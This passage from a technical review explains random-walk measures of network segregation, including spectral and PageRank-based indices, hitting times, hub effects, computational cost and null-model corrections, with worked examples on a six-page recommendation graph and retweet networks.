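where S is the average score of v's connected cluster. Echenique and Fryer proved that only one index satisfies this rule and two others. One is that stronger ties within the group never lower the index. The other is that the index equals d if everyone spends a share d of their time within the group. They called it the Spectral Segregation Index.

S is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of within-group ties, and it can be found by repeated averaging. In the six-page graph, every red page starts with a score of 1. Each round replaces a page's score with the sum of the scores of the red pages it links to, weighted by click probability. The scores of r1, r2 and r3 become 1, 1 and 0.5, then 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, then 0.625, 0.625 and 0.375. After many rounds, each further round multiplies every score by the same factor, about 0.81, which is the eigenvalue and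 therefore the index for red. Scaled to average 0.81, the scores are 0.93 for r1 and r2 and 0.57 for r3.

After n rounds, a page's unscaled score is the chance that a walk of n clicks from it has met only red pages. The eigenvalue is therefore the chance that a walk that has long stayed among red pages will stay for one more click. On average, such a walk takes 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.2, more clicks to leave. This is close to the average hitting time from red to blue, 5.3, so the spectral index is closely related to escape times.

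The index assumes that contacts are mutual, though a contact may matter more to one person than to the other. But recommendations often run one way. Page b3 links to b1 and b2, but neither links back, so the blue pages do not form the kind of network the index requires.

If the ties within a group form several separate clusters, the group's index is the average of the clusters' eigenvalues, weighted by cluster size. In Echenique and Fryer's example, eight black households form a cluster with an index of 0.72 and two form another with 0.25, so the average is 0.63. Ballester and Vorsatz (2013), in *Random–Walk–Based Segregation Measures*, let one household from each cluster spend 1 percent of its time with the other. The index rises to 0.72, because the joined cluster's eigenvalue is close to the larger of the original two. The scores of the two households in the small cluster fall from 0.25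 to almost 0, although their contacts have barely changed.

Echenique and Fryer stated that small changes in contacts cause small changes in the index, but this holds only while no clusters merge or split. On a site that often refreshes its recommendations, one new link could join two clusters and change the index sharply.

### Where a walk stops

Ballester and Vorsatz proposed an index without such jumps, which a journal published in 2014. A walker takes one step, then either continues with probability α or stops. The segregation index of a group is the chance that a walker who starts at a random member of the group meets another member in the place where the walk stops. The average walk has 1/(1 − α) steps. (In Coupette and colleagues' exposure measure, α was the chance of stopping.)

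On a recommendation graph, let s(v) be the chance that a walk from v stops on a red page, and let c(w) be 1 if w is red and 0 if it is blue. Then

s(v) = Σ p(v, w) · [(1 − α) · c(w) + α · s(w)],

or, for all pages at once, s = (1 − α)(I − αP)⁻¹Pc.

In the six-page graph with α = 1/2, both links from r1 lead to red pages, so s(r1) = ½ + ¼s(r2) + ¼s(r3). Page r2 has the same score as r1, so 3s(r1) = 2 + s(r3). Solving the other equations gives s(r3) = (1 + s(r1))/3, and therefore s(r1) = 0.875 and s(r3) = 0.625. A blue page's score is 1 − s(v), the chance of stopping on blue.

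| Page | Hitting time of the other colour | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 6 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| r2 | 6 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| r3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| b1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| b2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| b3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.39 |

With α = 0.5, the ranking is the same as for hitting times, except that b3 scores higher than r3, as it did on the bubble radius for sessions of four clicks. Longer walks give more weight to later steps, and r3 scores higher than b3 once α is above about 0.56.

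The average score is 0.79 for red and 0.48 for blue. Ballester and Vorsatz also divide each group's average by its share of the population, so that a group spread evenly over the network scores 1. This gives 1.58 for red and 0.96 for blue. Blue pages send two thirds of their links to other blue pages, yet walks from them stop on a blue page slightly less than half the time.

### The link to PageRank

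Just before its last step, a walk from a random red page is at page v with probability w(v). This probability is v's PageRank when random jumps land only on red pages. The red index is therefore

Σ w(v) · (the chance that one click from v leads to a red page).

With α = 1/2, w is 1/3 for r1, 1/4 for r2, 5/16 for r3, 1/12 for b1, 1/48 for b2 and 0 for b3. All clicks from r1 and r2 lead to red pages, as do half of those from r3, b1 and b2, so the sum is again 0.79. The formula makes the index practical for large networks, because PageRank needs only repeated passes over the links. Under this formula, a group also scores higher if its members can easily reach one another.

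Ballester and Vorsatz also proved that when some nodes change their links, the index changes by at most 2α/(1 − α) times the total PageRank of those nodes. For a fixed α, the index therefore changes little if those nodes have little PageRank. If they hold 1 percent of the PageRank, the index can change by at most 0.02 for α = 0.5 and about 0.11 for α = 0.85.

The index is also closely related to Coupette and colleagues' exposure measure. The chance that a walk stops on red equals the expected number of red pages it visits after the start, divided by the expected number of steps. If readers continue with probability 0.8, the expected number of steps is 4. The exposure of a page is then 4 times its chance of stopping on red, plus 1 if the page itself is red. For r1 this chance is 0.8, so its exposure is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, as found earlier.

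### Walks that leave and come back

Like total exposure, Ballester and Vorsatz's index accounts for readers who cross to the other side and return. If b1 links to b3 instead of r1, the hitting times from red stay the same, but red's index with α = 1/2 falls from 0.79 to 0.72 because fewer of the readers who leave come back.

Ballester and Vorsatz found such returns in citations among 140 economics journals in 18 fields. In their model, a researcher starts with a random article from one field and follows citations from journal to journal. Accounting journals seldom cite their own field, but its index rises as walks get longer, so the journals they cite often lead back to accounting. Urban and regional economics journals cite their own field about 11 times as often as an even spread would give, but this ratio falls by three quarters with longer walks (α = 0.85) because other fields seldom cite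 back.

In Spanish census data, the index also distinguished groups that live in small clusters from those that fill whole districts. Ballester and Vorsatz linked census tracts whose centres were less than 400 metres apart. Pakistanis had the highest normalised index, 23.6, even though including neighbouring tracts roughly halved their score. Russians ranked fourth on isolation within tracts but second on the new index. They were concentrated along parts of the coast, where neighbouring tracts were more likely to house other Russians.

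### Choosing α

A very low α makes the index a count of links to neighbours. As α approaches 1, differences between pages of the same group disappear, and each page's score approaches its group's share of the stationary distribution. In the six-page graph, that is 0.75 for every red page and 0.25 for every blue page. Ballester and Vorsatz mainly used α = 0.85, the usual value for PageRank, because it includes some effect of the wider network and is easy to compute. We can infer little from this choice about how far people actually travel.

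*Urban Segregation on multilayered transport networks* (Neira, Molinero and colleagues, 2023) relates α to travel time. The expected journey time is the average time per link divided by 1 − α, so the time people are willing to travel determines α. For browsing, an average session of 20 clicks gives α = 0.95. Red pages then score between 0.74 and 0.76, too narrow a range to show which pages are hardest to leave. Using a single α also assumes readers are as likely to stop after the first click as after the fiftieth.

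In Neira and colleagues' simulated city of 500 people, most of the walkers who preferred well-connected junctions ended up in the same few places, so they were less segregated than walkers who chose streets at random.

### Passage times compared with shuffled labels

Other urban researchers kept the escape time but added a baseline, because raw passage times depend on the size of the network and how common each group is, as *Disproportionate incidence of COVID-19 in African Americans correlates with dynamic segregation* (2020) notes. In *First-passage times to quantify and compare structural correlations and heterogeneity*, Bassolas and Nicosia (2020) divided the average hitting time from one group to another by the average after randomly reassigning the labels on the same graph. A ratio near 1 means that the groups are about as hard to reach as they would be by chance.

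There are 20 ways to colour three of the graph's six pages red and the other three blue. Averaged over all of them, a walk takes 1.87 clicks to reach the other colour. Dividing the observed averages, 5.33 clicks from red and 2.33 from blue, by 1.87 gives normalised times of 2.9 and 1.2. Blue pages are slightly harder to leave than expected by chance, but their normalised segregation index with α = 1/2 is below 1 because readers who reach red tend to stay there.

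Bassolas and Nicosia applied the method to a map of British constituencies, linking those that share a border. When they labelled each constituency by its majority in the 2016 Brexit referendum, the normalised time was 2.9 from Leave to Remain and 12.3 from Remain to Leave. When they assigned each label at random, with probabilities set by the constituency's vote shares, the times fell to 1.06 and 1.09. Most of the apparent segregation came from treating narrowly divided constituencies as if everyone in them had voted the same way.

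Passage times also show how deep a cluster is, which a short random walk cannot. In a grid model, Bassolas and Nicosia showed that the average time to leave a cluster grows roughly with the square of its depth. With α = 0.85, a walk averages 6.7 steps, so the segregation index is close to its maximum in the interior of any deep cluster. However, a few pages that take very long to leave can dominate an average passage time even when most readers leave quickly.

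*Quantifying ethnic segregation in cities through random walks* (2020) uses class coverage times for cities with many groups. Neira and colleagues describe these as the expected number of steps before a walk has visited a given share of all the groups.

### Links that join more than two nodes

A group chat or a jointly written paper can connect more than two people at once. A hypergraph represents each such connection as a single link, called a hyperedge, which may contain members of several groups. Counting links within and between groups does not work for hyperedges, because one with four red members and one blue member fits neither category.

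Failla and Rossetti (2025) introduced random walk hypersegregation in *Beyond boundaries*. It avoids the problem by looking at the nodes a walk visits. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (Laber and Klein, 2026) describes two versions. The meet-wise score is the share of visited nodes that belong to the starting node's group. The jump-wise score is the share of steps between visited nodes that stay within one group. In the guide's example, two walks of three steps start from the same node. Half of the visited nodes belong to its group, so the meet-wise score is 0.5. Only one of the four steps between visited nodes stays within one group, so the jump-wise score is 0.25.

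The meet-wise score counts every node along the walk as met, while Ballester and Vorsatz's index counts only the node where the walk stops. Both can count the starting node. In the six-page graph with α = 1/2, a fifth of walks from r1 stop at r1. This accounts for 0.2 of r1's score of 0.875, even though stopping there shows the reader no other red page.

Hypersegregation uses a fixed walk length instead of α, and Laber and Klein point out that its inventors give little guidance on choosing that length. The analyst must also define how a walker chooses the next member of a hyperedge, because there are several ways to do so. The method is slower than most alternatives because the analyst must simulate several walks from every node, then repeat them on randomised hypergraphs to compare the scores.

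## How size, density and uneven degree change the scores

The six-page example has twelve links and no real hub. YouTube and news graphs have tens of thousands of items, and a few of them can receive most of the links. Some scores change with the number of nodes, the number of links per node or the presence of hubs, even when the groups are no more separate than before. These changes are easiest to see in undirected graphs, such as friendship or retweet networks, where a walk can follow every link in either direction.

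### How long a visit lasts

In the long run, a random walk on a connected undirected graph visits each node in proportion to its degree. *Behavior and Sublinear Algorithm for Opinion Disagreement on Noisy Social Networks* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives node v's share of the visits as π(v) = d(v)/D, where d(v) is the degree of v and D is the sum of all degrees. These shares stay constant because the walk leaves a node u, which has share d(u)/D, equally often along each of its d(u) links. Every link therefore carries 1/D of the steps in each direction, and a node with d links receives d/D.

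Let D_R be the sum of the red degrees and c the number of links that cross between red and blue. The walk spends D_R/D of its time on red nodes and enters red on c/D of its steps. Dividing the time by the number of entries gives the average length of a visit to red:

average stay = D_R / c.

This is also the average hitting time of blue from the red nodes where walks enter. A border node with three crossing links counts three times as much in this average as a border node with one.

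An internal link adds 2 to D_R and a crossing link adds 1, so the average stay is 1 + 2 · (internal red links)/c. The average stay is calculated from the same counts as the E-I index. If the two groups have equal sums of degrees, it is 1 divided by the share of links that cross. In Sunstein's survey of blogs, 9 percent of links cross, which gives the 11 clicks calculated earlier.

Size alone does not change the average stay. If every user has four links inside the group and one outside, the average stay is 5 clicks whether the network has a hundred users or a hundred million. The average stay grows only when the ratio of internal to crossing links rises.

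Bassolas and Nicosia solved an example in which this happens. They rolled a grid into a cylinder and coloured the bottom row black and the M + 1 rows above it white. In each column, the top white node has three links and the other M have four, so their degrees add up to 4M + 3. One link per column leads to black, and the walk from the row next to the border takes exactly 4M + 3 steps on average to reach black. Going from 10 to 20 white rows raises this average from 39 to 79 steps, but it raises the average over all white nodes from 149 to 564, because most of the new nodes are far from the border.

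In directed graphs, the time a walk spends on each page replaces the page's degree. In the six-page graph, an endless walk spends a quarter of its time on blue pages and enters blue on one step in eight, so the average visit to blue lasts two clicks. Counting links gives three, because two of the blue pages' six outgoing links leave blue. This is too high because the count includes the two links on b3, a page that no walk ever enters.

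### A hub and 99 leaves

The average stay applies to readers who arrive from the other group. Readers who start inside a group can take much longer to leave, depending on where the links between the groups are.

Take a red hub with 99 leaves, which are nodes linked only to the hub, and add one link from the red group to a blue node. If the hub has the crossing link, it has 100 links in all. A walk at the hub crosses with probability 1/100 and otherwise goes to a leaf and comes straight back, so

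h(hub) = 1 + 0.99 · (1 + h(hub)),

which gives 199 clicks from the hub and 200 from any leaf.

If a leaf has the crossing link instead, a walk leaving the hub reaches that leaf only one time in 99, and from there it returns to the hub half the time. Crossing therefore takes about 198 trips of two clicks each.

| Crossing link is at | From the hub | From the leaf with the link | From the other leaves | Average over all 100 nodes | Average with a 20-click cap |
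|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the hub | 199 | – | 200 | 200 | 19.1 |
| a leaf | 396 | 199 | 397 | 395 | 19.5 |

Both graphs have 99 internal links, one crossing link and red degrees that add up to 199, so they get the same scores on the E-I index, its adaptive version, assortativity and modularity. The average stay is also the same, at 199 clicks. When the crossing link is at a leaf, half of the readers who arrive from blue go back on their first click and the other half take 397 clicks on average, which gives an overall average of 199.

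Long stays also take up more of a walk's time than short ones, so a reader picked at a random moment is more likely to be in the middle of a long stay. If T is the length of a stay, the average time left from a red node picked in proportion to its degree is

½ · (average of T² / average of T + 1).

If every stay lasted 199 clicks, such a reader would need 100 more clicks on average. The formula gives about 199 if the link is at the hub and about 395 if it is at a leaf. Hitting times therefore reflect both the number of links and how uneven the stays are.

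Bassolas and Nicosia's simplified method loses information because it ignores these differences between nodes. It treats each class as a single node and keeps only the share of links from each class to every other. On a grid with five colours placed at random, it gave 4.7 to 5.5 steps from one colour to another, while the exact averages were 7.0 to 8.9. A walk on the grid probably takes longer because it keeps going back over nodes it has already visited. When the same colours formed compact patches, the exact averages rose to between 51 and 326 steps.

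### Longer journeys, more pages and closed sets

A cap on session length hides most of the difference between the two hub graphs. With a 20-click cap, their average radii are 19.1 and 19.5, although one uncapped average is twice the other. The bubble radius saturates when most walks reach the cap t without crossing, because it is then close to t no matter how much later they would have crossed.

If each click has the same chance q of crossing, the hitting time is 1/q and the radius is (1 − (1 − q)^t)/q.

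| Hitting time | Radius, t = 20 | Radius, t = 100 | Walks that have not crossed after 20 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 12% |
| 100 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 95.2 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 99.8% |

With t = 20, the scores of a page a thousand clicks from the other side and a page ten thousand clicks away differ by less than 0.2. This is right for a reader with a 20-click session, since neither page offers a realistic way out, but it doesn't help an editor decide which page to repair.

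Structural bias has a separate problem. It is a sum over pages, so two identical copies of the six-page graph have twice the structural bias of one copy, although every reader's situation is the same. In Haddadan and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the politics graph has 20,476 pages, about 7,000 of them parochial, and the guns graph has 260, about 200 of them parochial. If the cap is 10 clicks, every parochial page has a radius between 5 and 10, so the structural bias is between 35,000 and 70,000 for politics and between 1,000 and 2,000 for guns. Divided by the number of pages, it is between 1.7 and 3.4 for politics and between 3.9 and 7.8 for guns, so guns has the higher score.

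A graph's segregation score is a maximum, so it needs no such division. A larger catalogue offers more chances for one video to be very hard to leave, but in the YouTube graphs in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, having more than three times as many videos changed the worst score by less than 2 percent, whether each video had five, ten or twenty links. The larger graphs contain the same popular videos plus less watched ones, so the part that is hardest to leave may be the same in the smaller and larger graphs.

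Whether journeys lengthen as a network grows depends on its shape. Xu and colleagues studied how much people's opinions differ when everyone keeps averaging their neighbours' views but random noise disturbs them. This disagreement depends on hitting times. Earlier work found that it grows in proportion to the number of nodes on a path or ring and logarithmically on a two-dimensional grid, but is constant on a star. Xu and colleagues found that it also approaches a constant on networks with a power-law degree distribution, where hubs keep most nodes a few steps apart.

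Directed graphs can also contain closed sets, which are groups of pages with no links to anything outside the group. On a site with five different recommendations per video, as few as six harmful videos can form a closed set by recommending only one another. The hitting time from any video in such a set to neutral content is infinite, so the graph's average and worst segregation scores are infinite too. In the six-page graph, replacing r3's link to b1 with one to r2 would make the red pages a closed set.

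Larger graphs are more likely to have closed sets. If these occur at random, about once per 50,000 videos, a graph of 5,000 videos has none about 90 percent of the time, while a graph of a million has about 20 on average. An analyst can report the share of pages with no way out separately and average over the rest, or use a measure that stays finite, such as the bubble radius or total exposure. Pages without outgoing links cause a similar problem, and Haddadan and colleagues exclude them in their definitions.

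### Reaching one page or a whole group

Some networks are so well connected that hitting times contain almost no information about groups. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that on many large undirected graphs the hitting time of a single node v, from any starting node, is close to

D / d(v),

the sum of all degrees divided by the degree of v. The right-hand side is also the average time a walk from v takes to return to v. A walk on a large graph wanders for so long before it finds v that its starting point no longer matters. What remains is how easy v is to hit, and that depends on its number of links.

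The result holds even for graphs with built-in groups. Von Luxburg and colleagues divided the nodes into two equal clusters, with links more likely within a cluster than between clusters. As the graph grows, hitting times divided by the graph's size converge to the same value for all nodes, as long as the average number of links per node to the other cluster also grows, however slowly. In simulations, the approximation was often very close with about a thousand nodes. The result mattered because many researchers had used hitting times in both directions as a distance that they expected to be short within clusters and long between them.

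Ottolini (2024), in *Hitting times in the stochastic block model*, calculated how much group structure affects the average number of steps a random walk takes to reach a given node. The stochastic block model is a random graph in which the probability of a link depends only on the groups of the two nodes. In Ottolini's example, two groups have 1,000 nodes each, and the probability of a link is 0.8 within a group and 0.2 between groups. Reaching a given node takes about 2,000 steps, and starting in the other group adds only 1.8. If the start and target are not linked, the walk takes another 2 steps. With a between-group probability of 0.02, Ottolini's formula gives about 37 extra steps for starting in the other group, still less than 2 percent of the total.

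The time to reach a whole group, unlike the time to reach one page, rises sharply as links between groups become rarer. In the first of Ottolini's graphs, each step crosses with a probability of about 0.2, so a walk reaches the other group after 5 steps on average. With a between-group probability of 0.02, it needs 41. To reach one particular page, a walk must first reach its group and then find the page among a thousand others, and the second search takes so long that it hides the time taken by the first. Bubble radii and segregation scores avoid this problem because they follow a walk only as far as the border.

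But part of the argument carries over. If we merge all blue nodes into one and ignore the links among them, the merged node has degree c and the degrees sum to D_R + c. The approximation then puts every red node about (D_R + c)/c steps from blue, which is the average stay plus one. So if a red group is well connected inside and its crossing links are spread over many nodes, all its members are about equally far from blue, and a link count is nearly as informative as a walk.

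*Mixing trichotomy for random walks on directed stochastic block models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for graphs with one-way links. The time before a walk jumps to another community, suitably rescaled, is close to exponentially distributed, so the chance of leaving soon depends little on how long the walk has already stayed. This holds from every starting node, so in this model the page a reader starts from has little effect on how long they take to leave the community.

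Recommendation graphs violate several conditions of these theorems. Von Luxburg and colleagues require links that work in both directions, no severe bottleneck, and a smallest degree that grows with the number of nodes. In nearest-neighbour graphs, for example, the smallest degree must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of nodes. They state that their results do not cover power-law graphs whose smallest degree stays constant. The hub-and-leaf graph breaks the same condition, because a leaf has one link however large the graph is. A recommendation list of five or ten items also stays the same length as the graph grows.

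The YouTube experiments also suggest that some harmful videos are much harder to leave than others. The smaller ten-link graph has about 15,100 harmful videos with 151,000 outgoing links. If every harmful video were about 719 clicks from neutral content, only about 210 of these links could lead to neutral content. Redirecting 50 more links there would lower the score by 19 percent, to about 580. In the experiment, 50 rewirings lowered it by nearly 80 percent, so the worst score must come from a bottleneck that a few links can open.

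### Eight scores on random networks

Retweet networks are usually small and sparse, with a few very popular accounts. To test how these properties affect the scores, Salloum and colleagues generated random networks without any groups, used METIS to split each one in two, and calculated eight scores. Each score should have been close to zero, or to its own neutral value if that isn't zero. None of the eight was for every network.

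| Score | More nodes, same average degree | Higher average degree | Larger hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWC | falls | falls | rises |
| Adaptive RWC | no change | falls | rises |
| Betweenness controversy | no change | reaches zero at about 10 links per node | rises |
| Dipole score | no change | falls | rises |
| Boundary polarization | no change | zero at 5 to 6 links per node, then negative | falls slightly in sparse networks |
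| E-I and adaptive E-I | no change | fall | fall slightly in sparse networks |
| Modularity | no change | falls from at most about 0.5 | falls slightly in sparse networks |

Average degree distorted the scores most. The 203 Twitter networks that Salloum and colleagues collected had about 3 links per node on average, well within the range where random networks score high. Sparse networks score high because they are easy to split into two groups with few links between them. In a chain of 1,000 users, each linked to the next, splitting the chain in the middle gives two groups with one crossing link out of 999, and a flipped E-I index of 0.998. A random network with three links per node has enough loosely attached branches for an algorithm to find a similar split with few crossing links.

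If an analyst colours the nodes of a random graph at random, as Preti and colleagues did, the expected E-I index depends on the sizes of the groups but not on the number of links. Density therefore affects scores based on link counts mainly through the choice of groups.

To test the effect of hubs, Salloum and colleagues drew each node's degree from a power law, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−γ). A lower γ produces larger hubs. RWC, adaptive RWC, the betweenness score and the dipole score all rose as γ fell, and these networks had to be much denser before the scores came close to zero.

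To see why RWC rises, suppose two accounts have 100 retweeters each, who retweeted nobody else, and a single link joins the two accounts. METIS groups each account with its own retweeters. With the two accounts as influencers, every walk that starts at a retweeter ends one step later on its own side, so RWC is 1. Reshuffling the links at random while keeping every degree still gives an RWC of 1, because each retweeter either links to one of the two accounts or links only to another retweeter and drops out of the main network.

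The same thing happened in real data. The retweet network for #translaw, from the 2019 Finnish elections, had an RWC of 0.68. Salloum and colleagues made random copies with the same degrees, split them again and found an average RWC of 0.74. The network for #leadersdebate, from the 2015 British election campaign, scored only 0.57, but its random copies averaged 0.27. #translaw looks more divided by RWC alone, but only #leadersdebate is more divided than its degrees explain. Salloum and colleagues think #leadersdebate scored lower because its network was larger and denser.

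Smaller networks tended to have higher RWC scores, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between size and score across all 203 networks. In the random copies, the correlation with RWC was −0.67 for size and −0.68 for average degree. Networks with an average degree below four still had an average RWC of about 0.45 after randomisation. The number of nodes and links was enough to predict much of the original score for four measures (the two E-I indices, modularity and boundary polarization), but the other four, including RWC, required the full list of node degrees.

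The effect of density on RWC matters for experiments that change how active people are. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues used survey answers to find that showing people opposing views could make them more polarized. Salloum and colleagues point out that the treatment in such an experiment might also lead people to post and retweet more. That would make the network denser and lower its RWC, so an experiment that used RWC would reach the opposite conclusion.

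The last test varied the sizes of the groups, using the networks with 4.5 internal links per node described earlier. All eight scores changed with the balance in at least some settings, partly because of how the networks were made. The number of crossing links was set to 0.18 times the number of nodes in the larger group, in the smaller group, or in half the network. With 10,000 nodes and a 90/10 split, this gives 1,620, 180 or 900 crossing links. The flipped E-I index is then 0.87, 0.98 or 0.92, compared with 0.92 for equal groups. It changes here only because the number of crossing links does. The dipole score is more clearly sensitive to balance. Its formula includes a penalty for unequal groups, so it falls steadily as one group shrinks.

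### Popular items and added links

A hub in a retweet network has many links, so a walk rarely follows any particular one. In a recommendation graph, thousands of videos can link to a video that itself links to only five or ten. In the earlier example, a walk follows a given crossing link from the red hub on one visit in 100. On a popular video with five recommendations, viewers would follow a crossing link on one visit in five if they chose evenly. Changing the recommendations on a few popular harmful videos can therefore help many viewers, provided such videos exist.

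Fabbri and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly incoming links are spread across items. It is 0 when every item receives the same number and approaches 1 when a single item receives them all. The coefficient was at least 0.90 among harmful items on their YouTube graphs and at most 0.50 on the news graphs. For comparison, it would be 0.9 if a tenth of the items shared all incoming links equally, and 0.5 if half of them did.

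Fabbri and colleagues think this contrast partly explains why their adapted version of RePBubLik, which favours central pages, worked better on YouTube than on the news graphs. When popularity is fairly even, few pages lie on most readers' routes, so a link that helps one part of the graph does little for the rest.

The paper's own method, which recalculates the scores after every change, worked on both the YouTube and news graphs. A shortcut that picks all the changes at once from the initial scores did almost as well on YouTube because it chose mostly the same changes. On news, it came close only on the October graph and stalled on the other three. A plausible explanation is that the same few videos remain the bottleneck throughout on YouTube, while the worst news page changes as each one improves. Skewed popularity is probably only part of the explanation, because the news graphs also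 mix the two kinds of content more closely and link articles by text similarity.

Hubs can also be given too many new links, because each one helps less than the one before. In the hub-and-leaf graph, a second crossing link at the hub shortens the journey from there by 99 clicks, a third by 33 and a fourth by 17. This is why the RWC-based method levelled off in Haddadan and colleagues' experiments, and why it helps that RePBubLik+ penalises pages that already have new links, especially in fragmented graphs.

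### The cost of computing the scores

Inverting a matrix with n rows takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many pages take a thousand times as long. Memory is also a limit. The larger YouTube graphs have about 45,000 harmful videos, so the fundamental matrix has about 2 billion entries. At eight bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, more than half the memory of the server that Fabbri and colleagues used. Bassolas and Nicosia solved their equations exactly for networks of up to about 10,000 nodes. For larger networks, they sampled between 10,000 and a million walks from every node.

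Finding the best swap by trying every possible one and inverting the matrix again each time would take time proportional to n⁵. Fabbri and colleagues avoid this by using their formula for the effect of a swap, which needs only three entries of the current matrix and scores. They also consider only the most relevant new neutral video for each harmful one, because the choice of neutral target does not affect the segregation scores. In their tests, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of videos, while the adapted RePBubLik did not finish within 24 hours on the larger graphs.

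Power iteration adds up the hitting-time series one click at a time, and each round takes one pass over the links. The number of rounds depends on how long walks stay before leaving. If the worst page has a hitting time of 719 and the chance of leaving is roughly constant, reducing the error to 1 percent takes about 3,300 rounds. A radius capped at t clicks takes exactly t rounds on any graph.

Haddadan and colleagues' bound says how many sampled walks are enough to estimate every page's radius. For a million pages, a session of 20 clicks, an error of at most half a click and a 5 percent chance of failure, it requires

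(20² / 0.5²) · ln(2 · 1,000,000 / 0.05) = 1,600 · 17.5 ≈ 28,000

walks from each page. That is 28 billion walks and up to 560 billion clicks. The table compares this with the alternatives for a graph of a million pages with ten links each.

| Method | What it gives | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counting links | Average stay, if the links work both ways | 10 million |
| Power iteration, 20 rounds | Exact radius of every page, t = 20 | 200 million |
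| Power iteration, 3,300 rounds | Uncapped hitting time of every page | 33 billion |
| Sampled walks, 28,000 per page | Radius of every page within 0.5, t = 20 | up to 560 billion |
| Matrix inversion | Exact hitting times and visits between all pairs | up to 10¹⁸ |

The sampling bound overstates the number of walks needed. Because walk lengths run from 1 to t, the standard inequality behind the bound requires fewer than half as many, about 12,600 per page. On saturated graphs, however, an error of half a click is larger than the difference in score between hitting times of 1,000 and 10,000, and reducing the error to a tenth of a click takes 25 times as many walks.

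Sampling takes far less computation when one average over the whole graph is enough. An analyst can repeatedly pick a page at random and run one walk of at most 20 clicks from it. Haddadan and colleagues' formula, applied to a single quantity, gives about 5,900 walks in total to estimate the average radius to within half a click, with the same 5 percent chance of failure, however many pages the graph has. Xu and colleagues use a similar idea for opinion disagreement. Calculating it exactly takes time proportional to n³, but they could estimate it on networks of more than 50 million nodes by running short walks from a selected subset of nodes.

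## Group labels and comparison with random graphs

Every score described so far needs a colour for each node. Sometimes the colours come from outside the graph. Menghini and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic categories, Fabbri and colleagues used other researchers' manual classification of YouTube channels, and studies of the US Congress can use party membership. Most retweet networks have no such labels, so researchers divide the graph with an algorithm such as METIS and calculate the score for the resulting groups.

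An algorithm finds the strongest division in the links, whatever its cause. Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, showed this with a network of calls and texts among about 200 undergraduates. They rewired it step by step so that students whose parents had similar incomes were more often in contact, while every student kept the same opinions and the same number of links. The modularity of the groups that the Leiden algorithm found rose steeply, and the rewiring explained 65 to 80 percent of its variation. The modularity of groups based on opinion hardly changed. Anyone who took the algorithm's groups for political camps would have wrongly reported growing polarization.

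### Groups in random graphs

Algorithms also find groups in graphs with no group structure. Stępień and colleagues generated random graphs with 500 nodes and ten links per node on average, and gave every node a random opinion. Dividing the nodes by whether their opinion was positive or negative gave a modularity of −0.007, while dividing them with the Leiden algorithm gave 0.277.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* attributes the high modularity of random graphs to the enormous number of ways to divide them. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split 100 nodes into two halves. If the nodes have 150 random links, a typical split leaves about 74 links inside the halves, give or take 6. But an algorithm searches for the best split, and among so many there are some that leave far more links inside.

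*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews proofs that the highest modularity in a random graph falls roughly as 1 divided by the square root of the average degree, so halving it takes four times as many links. In random graphs where every node has the same large number of links, r, some split into two halves has a modularity of about 0.76/√r. Getting this below 0.05 would take about 230 links per node. Even in a random graph where half of all possible links exist, there is almost certainly a split into halves that gives nearly every node more links to its own half than to the other.

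*The Peculiar Phase Structure of Random Graph Bisection* (Percus, Istrate and colleagues, 2008) describes a threshold at an average degree of about 1.39, below which one can almost always halve a large random graph without cutting any links, because it consists of many separate pieces. At an average degree of 2, the paper's simulations imply that the best split cuts only about 4 percent of the links, which gives a flipped E-I index of 0.92. Researchers usually keep only the largest connected piece of a network, which rules out splits that cut nothing, but the loosely attached branches mentioned earlier still allow splits that cut very few links.

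### Three null models

To judge a division that an algorithm found, one therefore has to know how high random graphs score, as *When are networks truly modular?* argued. This depends on what the random graphs have in common with the observed one. Salloum and colleagues used three null models, each of which keeps everything the previous one keeps and adds something:

| Null model | What every random copy keeps | What the copies randomise |
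|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi (d = 0) | The number of nodes and links | Who has many links, and to whom |
| Configuration model (d = 1) | Also each node's degree | Whom each node links to |
| Degree-pair model (d = 2) | Also how many links join nodes of each pair of degrees | Which nodes of those degrees link to each other |

The configuration model copies a network by cutting every link in the middle and joining the loose ends at random. In a network of 4,000 users and 6,000 links, about the average size and density of the Twitter networks that Salloum and colleagues studied, two users with three links each would have 0.00075 links between them on average, the same as any two users in the Erdős–Rényi model. Two users with 300 links each would have about 7.5 links between them, since this version allows repeated links. Users with very many links are therefore likely to be linked to each other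 in the configuration model, while the Erdős–Rényi model has no such users.

Models later in the sequence preserve larger patterns, until the only possible copy is the original network. The network's score would then equal the average score of its copies, however divided it was. Choosing a null model therefore means deciding which features of a network count as background and which as evidence of segregation.

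### Subtracting the random score

Salloum and colleagues chose the configuration model. If Φ(G) is any score of a network G, and ⟨Φ(G_CM)⟩ is its average over configuration-model copies of G, the corrected score is

Φ(G) − ⟨Φ(G_CM)⟩.

They made 500 copies of each network and reran the partitioning algorithm on each one, so the average accounts for the groups the algorithm finds in noise. The corrected RWC is 0.30 for #leadersdebate and −0.06 for #translaw.

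A second version divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. This measures how unusual the excess is rather than how large. A network that exceeds its copies by 0.05 when their standard deviation is 0.01 scores 5, while one that exceeds them by 0.30 when the standard deviation is 0.10 scores 3. Salloum and colleagues warn that the copies' scores may not follow a normal distribution, so one can't just look up the result in a table of significance levels.

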